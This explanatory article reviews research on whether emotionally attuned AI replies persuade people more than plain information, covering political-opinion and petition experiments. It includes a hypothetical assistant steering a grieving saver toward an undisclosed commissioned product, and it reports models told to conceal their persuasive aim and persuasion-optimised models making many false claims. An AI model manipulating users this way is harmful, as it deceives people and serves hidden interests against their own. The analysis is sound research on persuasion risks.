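# Emotional attunement as an instrument of AI persuasion and manipulation

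## What emotional attunement is and how its influence is measured

Emotional attunement means detecting a person's apparent emotional state and fitting a reply to it, for example by validating the feeling, offering reassurance or restating the feeling in other words. Friends, nurses and counsellors do this daily, and large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it in text and speech. The usual worry is that a user who feels understood will trust the system more, and then believe or do something that suits whoever runs it. Researchers can test each of these steps if they define exactly what attunement is and what would count as an effect of it.

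### Attunement, emotional appeals and personalisation

Studies and press reports often conflate attunement with emotional appeals and personalisation. Suppose a user writes to an assistant, "My rent has gone up again and I'm worn out. Is it worth joining the tenants' union?"

An attuned reply starts by acknowledging the user's tiredness: "Another rise on top of everything else sounds exhausting, and it makes sense that one more thing to join feels like a lot. Shall we look at what membership involves, or would you rather leave it for tonight?" The scoring guide in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes this kind of validation as making users feel that "my feelings are reasonable". The reply doesn't argue for or against joining the union. Attunement is a way of answering, and a reply can be attuned whatever its aim, or without having one.

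An emotional appeal is a message meant to arouse an emotion, such as guilt or outrage, regardless of what the person felt before. For example, a tenants' union's chatbot might tell a user who has mentioned neither anger nor guilt, "While you wonder, your neighbours are packing their children's things into boxes. Your landlord is counting on you to stay at home. How will you feel if the family downstairs goes next?" The union could print the same words on a leaflet for every flat in the building.

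Personalisation fits a message to data about the person, such as age, politics or stated reasons. An AI system can do this without responding to the person's feelings, for example by saying, "You told me that you rent in Leeds and that your contract ends in March. The Leeds branch helps members with renewals, and on your income the fee would be £4 a month."

A single message can combine emotional attunement, emotional appeal and personalisation, and researchers' definitions of them overlap. In *Listening and Mirroring*, Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a virtual-reality counsellor whose "verbal attunement" consisted of validation, light reassurance, reflection of emotion and a little personalisation, in the form of references to details the participant had given. The scoring scheme of *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how well models personalise, includes "emotional adaptation" and penalises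 a neutral reply to an excited user. Other definitions are easier to tell apart. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave some models an "Emotional Activation" strategy, an emotional appeal that used vivid imagery and talk of injustice to stir empathy and moral outrage. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried several forms of personalisation, the simplest of which gave the model the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. Neither the emotional appeal nor this simple personalisation requires the model to notice a mood and respond to it, so neither can show by itself what attunement does.

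Warmth is similar to attunement, but a reply can be warm without responding to a person's feelings. Users have been able to turn ChatGPT's warmth up or down since December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). On its help page, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, illustrates the warmer setting with a request for job-interview tips and a reply that opens "You've got this." The request expresses no feeling, so the reply is friendly but not attuned. Unlike friendliness, attunement involves judging what someone feels, and that judgment can be wrong. The questionnaire in *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence in conversation, therefore has people check whether a reply's claim about their emotional state matches what they had expressed, whether it showed suitable uncertainty ("It sounds like"), and whether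 the model adjusted after they reacted or clarified.

Attunement is also different from agreement. A reply can acknowledge that the tenant is worn out and still point out that the rent rise is legal. It becomes sycophantic when it endorses something it should correct, because sycophancy means agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to measure sycophancy. It holds that acknowledging an experience can be appropriate, but counts validating a claim or self-assessment that needs correction as a failure.

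### How a language model comes to write attuned replies

A language model's ability to attune to emotion begins in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of mostly human writing. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) points out that an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a model needs some grasp of emotional dynamics to predict well. Fiction, forum threads and recorded conversations also contain many examples of people consoling one another.

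In the next stage, post-training, developers teach the model to play a character, typically a helpful assistant. They can't specify how the character should behave in every situation. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, suggests that in situations the developers haven't covered, the model may fall back on patterns of human behaviour it absorbed in pretraining, including emotional responses. Sometimes developers specify an emotional style themselves. A version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, describes the default conversational style as warm, empathetic and helpful.

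Human ratings then shape the character further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the procedure that became standard. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those examples. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored higher. If raters tend to pick replies that acknowledge a user's distress, the reward model scores such replies higher and the assistant writes more of them, without anyone having to write a rule about sympathy.

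Some developers collect ratings for this purpose. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had three language models continue each emotional-support dialogue from the same point, then showed annotators the replies in pairs. Three people judged each of about 2,800 pairs, and the majority decided the label. Ordinary users also supply ratings. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of ChatGPT asking a user to choose between two replies, a choice that presumably helps train a later reward model. How much raters favour warmth, and what happens when models are trained to win their approval, are both contested.

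A more direct method is warmth training, which further trains a finished model to sound more empathetic and friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, collected 1,617 real conversations, rewrote each of the model's replies to be warmer while keeping the content the same, and trained five models on the result. To check that the style had changed, they used a score that compares how likely a text is after "The friend said" with how likely it is after "The stranger said". The score measures how close the tone is but not whether it suits the person.

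An operator, the company that deploys a model in its own product, may not need to train the model to make it attuned. It can instead write a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. In the study by Gomez and colleagues, the attuned counsellor and its neutral counterpart used the same model and software and differed mainly in their prompts. The attuned counsellor's prompt instructed it to offer brief validation, use non-judgemental wording and reflect the emotional meaning in the participant's answer. The neutral counterpart's prompt instructed it to use professional, task-focused language and not to interpret emotions. Attunement is therefore easy for both companies and experimenters to add or remove.

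None of this settles whether a model feels anything. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's account, traces emotional language in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to internal patterns of activity that represent emotion concepts and influence what the model writes. The paper calls these "functional emotions" and states that they do not imply subjective experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), by outside researchers, examines whether even the word "functional" is apt, given what emotions do in biological systems. Emotional language can affect a user whether or not the model has feelings, just as a printed condolence card can comfort its reader.

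### How a persuasion experiment works

People who talk to a sympathetic assistant and later change their minds might have changed them anyway, so experimenters use random assignment. They recruit participants, often online and for pay, and ask them how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant either to talk to a model instructed to argue for one side or to join a control group. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, British adults exchanged between two and ten turns with a model about one of 707 political issues. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, control participants used the same chat window but discussed a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

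Each part of the design rules out a rival explanation. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, temperament and politics. A control conversation gives the comparison group the same experience of chatting with a machine and answering the question twice. The initial rating shows where people started, so the analyst can correct for chance differences between the groups.

In a hypothetical experiment, 300 people rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre", and a computer divides them into three groups of 100. The first group has a neutral conversation about recycling. The second hears a plainly spoken model argue for the charge. The third hears the same argument, with the same facts, from a model that also responds to the participants' apparent feelings.

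| Group | Mean before | Mean after | Effect against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control conversation | 40 | 43 | |
| Plain persuasion | 40 | 52 | 9 pp |
| Attuned persuasion | 40 | 54 | 11 pp |

People in the plain group moved by 12 points, but the control group moved by 3 without hearing any argument, perhaps because some people softened their answers when they saw the question again. The effect of each conversation is therefore its group's final figure minus the control group's, which is 52 − 43 = 9 percentage points (pp) for the plain conversation and 54 − 43 = 11 pp for the attuned one. The effect of attunement itself is the gap between the two persuasive groups, 54 − 52 = 2 pp, so a study needs a plain persuasive group to measure it. A headline writer could describe the same 2 pp as "22 per cent more persuasive", since 2 is 22 per cent of 9.

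The comparison also fails if the attuned model argues a different case. Researchers can check for this partly by tracking information density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. A model that uses half its words to express sympathy may make fewer such claims, and the difference between the groups would then combine a gain from sympathy with a loss from giving less information.

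Detecting a small difference between groups requires a large sample. Suppose that ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 100 people per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 25 × √(2/100), or about 3.5 points, and the 95 per cent margin of error is about 7 points either way. The invented 2 pp difference would be too small to distinguish from chance. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 4,800 people per group, or fewer if the analyst adjusts for the ratings taken beforehand. An average also doesn't show how many people moved, since 9 pp could mean that everyone shifted by 9 points or that one person in five shifted by 45.

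Many studies of empathetic AI measure how people perceive the AI. Gomez and colleagues, for example, asked participants how empathetic, positive, humanlike or eerie the counsellor seemed. Such ratings can show that people noticed the attunement, but not whether their beliefs or choices changed.

### Why opinions and actions can come apart

A rating on a scale is an attitude outcome, while a behavioural outcome is an act that researchers can observe, such as signing a petition, donating money or staying in a conversation. In the 2026 experiments, the model tried to persuade participants to sign real British petitions. It was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them, and the researchers explained the study to them afterwards. Participants counted as signers only if they completed every step, including entering a name and an email address. The effect is the difference, in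 percentage points, between the shares of treated and control participants who sign. If 30 of 100 treated participants and 20 of 100 control participants sign, the effect is 10 pp. An effect of 10 pp on an agreement scale is a different quantity because it compares ratings rather than shares of people.

A technique could change people's attitudes without changing their actions, or the reverse. Suppose one participant's rating rises from 30 to 45 on the scale. He adds 15 points to his group's attitude change, but he still opposes the petition and does not sign it. Another participant begins and ends at 95. She adds nothing to the attitude change, but she signs because the conversation has given her a reason to act today. Political scientists call the change in him persuasion and the change in her mobilisation. Acting also requires something that giving a rating does not, such as time, money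 or an email address for a campaign's database. Some acts, such as staying for another half-hour of chat, don't correspond to any opinion a survey would be likely to ask about.

### A bereaved saver and a commission

A woman whose husband died five weeks ago asks an assistant on a financial website which of two savings products to choose for the money he left. One lets her withdraw at any time. The other pays slightly more interest but locks the money away for five years. The website's operator earns a commission only on the five-year product, and nobody has told her this. She mentions that she is sleeping badly and wants to get at least one thing settled.

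The assistant might begin, "I'm so sorry. When so much has changed at once, it makes sense to want one thing settled." It could then continue, "The five-year product would do that, and you needn't think about it again," or equally, "The easy-access account settles it for now and leaves you free to change your mind in the spring." The sympathy fits her state in both versions, but in the first the assistant uses her wish, accurately reflected, as the argument for the sale. The five-year product may be right for her if she has a steady income and other savings to draw on, but the assistant would have to ask her about both to find out.

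The commission gives the operator a motive to make the sale. The sale becomes an unstated goal of the assistant if something steers the assistant towards it without her knowledge. A line in the system prompt would do this, and so would routinely keeping whichever version of the assistant sells more, even if no one wrote the goal down.

This example raises three questions. Does attunement add influence, so that more people in her position would choose the five-year product after the sympathetic reply than after a plain one with the same facts? Does the attunement serve her goal or the operator's, and how could anyone outside the company find out? If every sentence in the reply were true, what would make the attunement manipulation, a word that philosophers and lawmakers define in competing ways?

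## Whether emotional or personalised language changes beliefs more than information does

Few researchers have compared a sympathetic reply with a plain one that contains the same facts, which is the comparison needed for the saver's case. Many have instead given a model personal data about the listener, or told it to argue with stories, moral values or evidence, and then measured how far the listener's opinion moved. In the largest of these experiments, which were about politics, models moved opinions most when they made many factual claims. Personal data added little, and two well-regarded psychological techniques did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. How far these results extend to attunement depends on exactly what the experimenters varied.

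### The case for personal data and emotional language

A debate experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), supports the idea that tailored arguments are persuasive. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026), by Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, reports that more than 800 people took part and that GPT-4, when it had basic demographic information about its opponent, raised the odds of a change of opinion by just over 80 per cent compared with a human debater. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if a human debater changed the opinions of 40 people in every 100, the model would change those of about 55.

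That comparison sets a model with personal data against a person, so it changes two things at once. GPT-4 might have won because it knew its opponent's age and politics, or because it argues well with anyone. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing the same model with and without it. Carrillo and colleagues cite earlier work that found personalised messages written by language models had a modest but reliable advantage over untargeted ones.

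Carrillo and colleagues' own study, Talk2AI, comes closer to addressing emotional language. They asked 770 adults in Italy to hold four conversations, a week apart, with one of four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 or a small Mistral model. Each person discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation, and kept the same topic throughout. After each conversation, participants used a slider to rate how much it had changed their views. The researchers then looked for which of 58 features of the people and conversations best predicted these ratings.

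Trust in language models, measured with a questionnaire, was the strongest predictor of reported change. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or fonder of effortful thinking also tended to report more change. The emotional content of the model's replies also improved the predictions, though less, and the paper's full title attributes persuasion to "trust in AI and emotional appeals".

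Talk2AI's design can't support that causal claim. The study is better evidence about who feels influenced by a model than about which words influence them. The researchers randomly assigned people to models but not to emotional language, and no control group had a neutral conversation. Their software scored each text for eight emotions, such as anger, sadness and joy, but a reply can score high on sadness because it consoles someone or because it describes a flood. With OpenAI's model, people reported more change when the model's text contained more disgust and their own contained more joy, which is hard to explain as an effect of sympathy. Participants also estimated their own change, and those who trust chatbots may be more willing to credit one with changing their minds. People who began with strong convictions seldom reported weaker ones later. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that stable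 traits and trust mattered more than passing features of the conversation.

### Eight strategies on 707 political issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, describes experiments in which the model received one of eight randomly chosen instructions before each conversation. One was to present plenty of facts and evidence. Another was to practise deep canvassing, a doorstep technique in which the canvasser draws out a voter's views and listens at length before arguing. A third was to tell stories, and a fourth was to use moral reframing, which presents a policy as serving values the listener already holds. Others were to appeal to what most people think, to imitate the rhetoric of parliamentary debate, or to choose freely among all these techniques. The eighth, the basic prompt, was only to be as persuasive as possible.

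Compared with the control group, conversations moved opinions by 8.34 percentage points (pp) under the basic prompt and 10.60 pp under the information prompt. Averaged directly across the studies, the information prompt's advantage over the basic prompt was 2.29 pp (95 per cent confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75). The second most persuasive prompt beat the basic prompt by 1.37 pp. Deep canvassing and moral reframing both did significantly worse than the basic prompt, although both have worked when people used them to persuade other people.

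The paper reports a sample of 76,977 participants, and a February 2026 correction concerns that wording. One person could complete more than one conversation, so the number is more safely read as a count of responses than of different people. Either way, the sample is large enough to measure effects of a fraction of a point.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising a model's replies. They gave the model the participant's starting opinion and written reasons, trained it on conversations that included personal data, or used a reward model with access to such data to pick the best of several candidate replies. The last two methods used age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in one's opinion and the importance of the issue. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a base effect of 8.5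 points, and no single method in any study added more than 1 point. The interval excludes both zero and a large effect, at least for this kind of data, so demographic knowledge is unlikely to explain most of GPT-4's lead over human debaters.

The researchers counted fact-checkable claims to find out what drove the effects. The information prompt produced the most. With that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Strategies that led to more claims also persuaded more, with a correlation of 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. The correlation is based on only eight prompts, so the interval around it is very wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all conditions in the three studies, information density explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive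 effect.

However, the experiment randomised prompts, not claims. A model told to cite evidence may also sound more confident or stay closer to the subject, and any of these could contribute to the effect. A second result in the same paper suggests that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, and had the system send that one. This procedure can favour any feature of a reply, including warmth. With open-source models, it raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 pp and the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, the additional claims would account for about 0.35 pp of the gain. That rate comes from a different comparison and may not apply here, and a well-chosen claim may persuade more than an average one. Still, most of the gain is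 unexplained, and tone is one possible explanation.

### The same arguments in different forms

Argyle, Busby and colleagues tried to hold content constant in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). In their two survey experiments, nearly 3,700 American adults gave their views on immigration or school curriculums, and a language model then argued against those views (described in Petrova, 2026, *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*).

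The model did so in one of four ways. Some participants read a single generic paragraph, the strongest the model could write. Others read a paragraph tailored to their demographic details. A third group debated with the model for six turns. The last group had a motivational interview, a therapy technique that uses reflective questions to help people find their own reasons to change. The researchers used machine-learning tools to check that the core arguments were the same in every group.

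People moved roughly 2.5 to 4 pp towards the opposing side, and neither tailoring nor interaction moved them further than the generic paragraph did. Motivational interviewing was often the least effective approach. If the researchers divided their participants evenly, each group had about 370 people. If the ratings also had a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier worked example, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about ±3.6 pp before any adjustment for starting opinions. The experiments could therefore have missed an advantage as large as the information prompt's, and could even more easily have missed one of half a point.

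Hackenburg and colleagues found the opposite about conversation. In *Levers*, talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 pp further than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and talking with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 pp further. The disagreement may be due to the larger sample or to a difference in content. A model that talks for seven turns can bring up evidence that doesn't fit in a 200-word message, whereas Argyle and colleagues kept the arguments the same. If content explains the disagreement, conversation persuades largely because it lets the model say more.

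Evidence from election campaigns fits this account. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots discuss candidates with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, both their study and *Levers* attribute persuasion more to an accumulation of fact-based claims than to psychological manipulation. The two papers appeared in different journals but share two authors, so their agreement is not fully independent.

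### Slowing the machine to human speed

If information is what persuades, a model should lose its advantage over human persuaders when it can deliver less of it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) first established that the advantage existed, then tested this prediction. In the three studies that measured attitudes, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or a model. The human persuaders included 132 ordinary survey workers, 87 winners of a persuasion tournament, 56 elite competitive debaters and 19 professional canvassers. All the models followed the information strategy from *Levers*.

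Every human group was persuasive, with effects ranging from 4.7 percentage points for the survey workers to 8.3 for the debaters. The models outperformed every group by at least 4.6 points. The canvassers, half of whom had held about 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers, had an effect of 6.9 points, about the same as the tournament winners.

To try to close the gap, the researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours with a tool that showed how each past conversation had changed the listener's views and what the AI would have written at any point. They also made some models keep to human message lengths and wait before replying.

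| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before reply | Effect compared with unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 s | −6.0 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 s | −4.1 pp |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 s | −4.2 pp |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 s | |

A model held to human speed and length persuaded people as well as the coached debaters did. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37 without those limits, over the same number of turns. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the analysts could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

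Participants' ratings of their partners provide the most relevant evidence on attunement. Under the constraint, ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, while ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues read this as a sign that the constraint mainly affected information and had less effect on rapport. That is a fair reading of the sizes, but 6.8 points isn't trivial. A 55-word reply has less room both for evidence and for acknowledging what someone has just written, and persuasion fell along with both kinds of rating. The results show that speed and length matter, but they don't show that the whole loss of persuasion came from presenting fewer facts.

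In 71 per cent of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the partner's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the models outperformed them by 6.0 percentage points. But the persuaders chose and reported their own approaches. A debater might turn to open questions when a partner seems immovable, which would make listening look less effective than it is. The comparison also groups storytelling with listening.

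These experiments also bear on the claim in Carrillo and colleagues' title, that models can persuade only susceptible people. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the models' advantage over humans in 49 subgroups of participants, defined by demographic, political and psychological characteristics. The advantage was statistically significant in 45 and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 pp. An advantage over humans isn't the same as a total effect, but if the models had persuaded only a small susceptible minority, one would expect larger differences between the groups. The advantage varied most with participants' initial views. It was 8.7 pp among those who leaned against the proposal and 3.7 pp among those who leaned towards it, some of whom could not move much further.

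### Inaccurate claims

Information density counts false claims as well as true ones, so the finding that information persuades doesn't mean that accurate information does. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues had a search-enabled model check 466,769 claims and compared a sample of its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate, but accuracy was lower where persuasion was higher. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under the information prompt and 78 per cent under other prompts. That version was also 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

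In the conditions that an algorithm picked out as the most persuasive, models moved opinions by 15.9 percentage points and made 22.5 claims per conversation. They got 30 per cent of those claims wrong, against 16 per cent on average. Falsehood itself does not seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims and persuaded no better. A likelier explanation for the errors is that a model pushed to make a great many claims runs out of good ones and keeps making more.

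In the experiments with expert persuaders, participants were barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues consider three explanations for why making many claims is persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that the listener cares about, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, people don't weigh the evidence. A long list of figures would then persuade by the impression it makes, much as a sympathetic tone might, and a listener could be just as mistaken to rely on it. This would weaken the contrast between information and emotion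 that frames much of the debate.

### How long the change lasts

In the first study of *Levers*, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants from the experiments with expert persuaders rate the same proposals again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too little to distinguish from zero.

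The elaboration likelihood model, an influential psychological theory, predicts that opinions last longer when people have thought hard about the arguments than when they have relied on surface cues such as a speaker's confidence. The AI models retained about a seventh of their persuasive effect and the humans about a twentieth, though both figures are too uncertain to rank with confidence. The experiments therefore did not show that the AI models' effects faded faster, which one might have expected because long replies that arrive within a second leave little time for objections. Neither set of experiments compared how long opinions lasted after being changed by sympathy or by evidence, so whether emotional persuasion fades sooner remains open.

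Persuasion can matter when a decision is hard to undo, even if little of its effect lasts. For example, a saver can be committed to a five-year product even if she preferred it only on the afternoon she signed for it.

### How close these experiments come to attunement

The personal data given to the models in *Levers* included a participant's party and education, but not whether she was tired, frightened or grieving. Participants' written reasons for their opinions may have revealed feelings that a model could have responded to, but the researchers neither measured nor varied this. The finding that personalisation adds 0.43 pp therefore applies only to demographic and political facts. Someone's state of mind might matter more than her party, since it changes from hour to hour and affects what she wants from the conversation, or it might matter less.

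The basic prompt isn't a neutral baseline either, because developers train assistants to be warm and empathetic by default. A model told only to be persuasive probably acknowledged feelings some of the time, as did a model told to give evidence. None of these political experiments removed sympathy from one group while keeping the facts the same. If attunement added the same point or two to every condition, comparing the prompts would not reveal it.

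Deep canvassing and motivational interviewing resemble attunement most, as both depend on drawing people out and reflecting what they say. Their weak results are evidence against the idea that listening is especially persuasive when a machine does it. But both techniques take up turns that could be used for arguments. Conversations in *Levers* averaged seven turns, so a model that spends the first three asking questions has four left to make its case. The results show that replacing arguments with listening makes a model less persuasive. The saver's assistant doesn't have to replace any arguments, because it can offer a sentence of condolence and then give the figures.

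Hackenburg and colleagues cite a closer parallel, a well-powered study of video conversations between people in which adding high-quality, non-judgemental listening did not make persuaders more persuasive. The result is consistent with the other evidence, but the persuaders were human, and listening without judgement is broader than responding to an emotion.

*The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied emotional fit itself. A small humanoid robot called NAO interviewed university students about sleep, caffeine and exams. Each of the robot's scripted lines had eight versions, one per basic emotion. Software transcribed each answer, translated it into English and estimated its main emotion, and the robot then spoke the matching version of its next line while its eyes changed colour. A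 comparison group heard neutral lines on the same subjects. With both groups, the robot cited research in favour of seven to nine hours' sleep and moderate caffeine.

Students rated the aligned robot higher for emotional responsiveness (29.1 against 22.3) and for understanding and trust (19.4 against 15.5), and they were more willing to attribute thoughts and feelings to it. Their agreement with its advice barely changed. The researchers call one change significant, a rise in agreement that moderate caffeine helps performance, but the p-value they report, 0.158, is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The aligned robot may still have had some influence, because eight of the 27 students in its group said in answer to a final open question that they would change their study strategies, compared with none of the 15 in the neutral group.

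Buracchio and colleagues conclude that the students perceived the robot's emotional alignment but that it did not facilitate persuasion. The design suits the question, but the sample is far too small to answer it. After exclusions, the analysis compared 19 students with 15. If answers on the seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error would be about one point, or 17 pp on a scale from 0 to 100, which is larger than the full effect of the most persuasive AI in *Levers*. Three interviews were excluded because the robot had misjudged the students' emotions too often. Excluding them shows what good alignment does, but it breaks the random assignment, and the result doesn't cover assistants that sometimes misjudge feelings.

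The settings of the political experiments also differ from the saver's. Participants were mostly paid survey workers who talked for about ten minutes with a stranger about a policy someone else had chosen. Probably few of them were in distress, so the replies had little distress to ease. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their findings may not extend to persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts. People who return to the same assistant every evening also differ from these participants.

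An experiment to settle the question for attitudes would independently vary whether a model made few or many claims and whether it made them plainly or with attention to what the person seemed to feel. Researchers would check that the attuned and plain versions contained the same claims, and would recruit people with a real worry about the subject, such as tenants facing a rent rise. With 3,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about 1.3 pp before any adjustment, small enough to detect an effect as large as that of the information prompt. Reducing the margin to 0.43 pp, the size of the personalisation effect, would take about 26,000 people per group.

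## Whether emotional language changes what people do

The models that changed political opinions most were those that made the most factual claims. But when Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models ask people to sign real petitions, using one of eight strategies, giving facts about the issue produced the fewest extra signatures. Stirring up empathy and outrage produced more, but so did the other six strategies, several of which had little to do with emotion.

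### Real petitions and eight strategies

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, an April 2026 preprint, describes two experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. The study used petitions from organisations such as Save the Children, the Woodland Trust and Compassion in World Farming. Treated participants talked to a model instructed not to reveal its persuasive aim, then saw the petition form in a pop-up window.

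In the first experiment, 8,000 people each talked to one of five models. Some models followed prompts built around information, and others followed a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200. Participants could also give away part of a cash bonus, or click a button repeatedly to earn the organisation 3p a click. In the paper's main result, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

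The second experiment, in March 2026, compared the eight strategies, with about 1,000 people for each and 2,000 in the control group.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Stir empathy and moral outrage with vivid imagery, perspective-taking and talk of injustice |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they failed to act |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act |
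| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who turns values into action |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to stated intentions to a pledge |
| Issue information | Give facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue |
| Impact information | Show how individual actions lead to measurable results |
| Combined | Use any of the above, or none |

One of the petitions called for an end to the suffering of mother pigs. A model using emotional activation might ask the participant to imagine being a sow in a crate too narrow to turn around in, then ask who could think that fair. A model using issue information might explain how long farmers keep sows in crates and what vets have found about the effects.

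Issue information raised signing by 16.2 pp, the least of the eight strategies, although it was among the best at changing attitudes. The combined strategy raised signing by 23.7 pp. Emotional activation therefore raised signing more than issue information did, but Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues describe the differences among the eight as small. With 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error for comparing two strategies is up to 4.4 pp before any statistical adjustment. The 7.5 pp gap between the combined strategy and issue information is larger than that, but strategies 2 or 3 pp apart can't be ranked with confidence.

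Even the weakest strategy had most of the effect of the strongest, so what the strategies had in common probably mattered more than how they differed. In all of them, participants had just spent several minutes discussing the petition when the form appeared, while control participants had been discussing something like recycling. Some of the extra signatures may have come from people who would have signed after any mention of the cause. Including a group that received only a plain request to sign would have shown how many.

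### Who changes their mind and who acts

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also checked whether larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. They found correlations of 0.05 and 0.18, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and concluded there was no evidence of a link.

These figures don't prove that there is no relationship. A correlation of 0.18 across only eight strategies, for example, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The reversal for issue information is stronger evidence, because the researchers planned that comparison before collecting the second experiment's data. Information had driven attitudes in earlier work and did again here, but it gave no comparable advantage in getting people to act.

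Attitudes moved mainly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Part of the difference in attitudes arose because prior supporters had little room to move up, since the first experiment defined them as people who answered above 5 on a seven-point scale.

So emotional language could matter more for action than the attitude experiments suggest. A vivid description of a sow in a crate may get a committed animal lover to sign a petition even if it tells her nothing new. But the petition results suggest that emotion is not the main thing that turns agreement into action, because emotional activation did not clearly outperform strategies such as making a plan or explaining what a signature achieves.

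### Petitions outside the experiment

*L'IA allunga le petizioni online, ma non porta più firme* (2026), a report by the Italian news agency AGI, describes a study by Cornell University researchers of 1.5 million Change.org petitions from before and after the site introduced an AI writing assistant. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got the tool eleven weeks before users in Australia, so the researchers could compare countries with and without it in late 2023.

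After the AI drafting tool arrived, petitions became longer and more alike, but no more likely to reach ten signatures. The share that attracted a comment within 30 days fell by about 5 per cent. Results also worsened on average among 4,611 people who had posted petitions both before and after the tool arrived. Isabel Corpus, the study's first author, told AGI that people usually reach a petition because someone they trust has shared it. Writers who let the tool draft their petitions may care less about sharing them.

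These findings are compatible with the experiments. The Change.org tool helped write a text that strangers might never see. In the experiments, the models talked directly to people who had agreed to take part, and those people then saw a form. A campaign using such models would still have to find people willing to talk to them.

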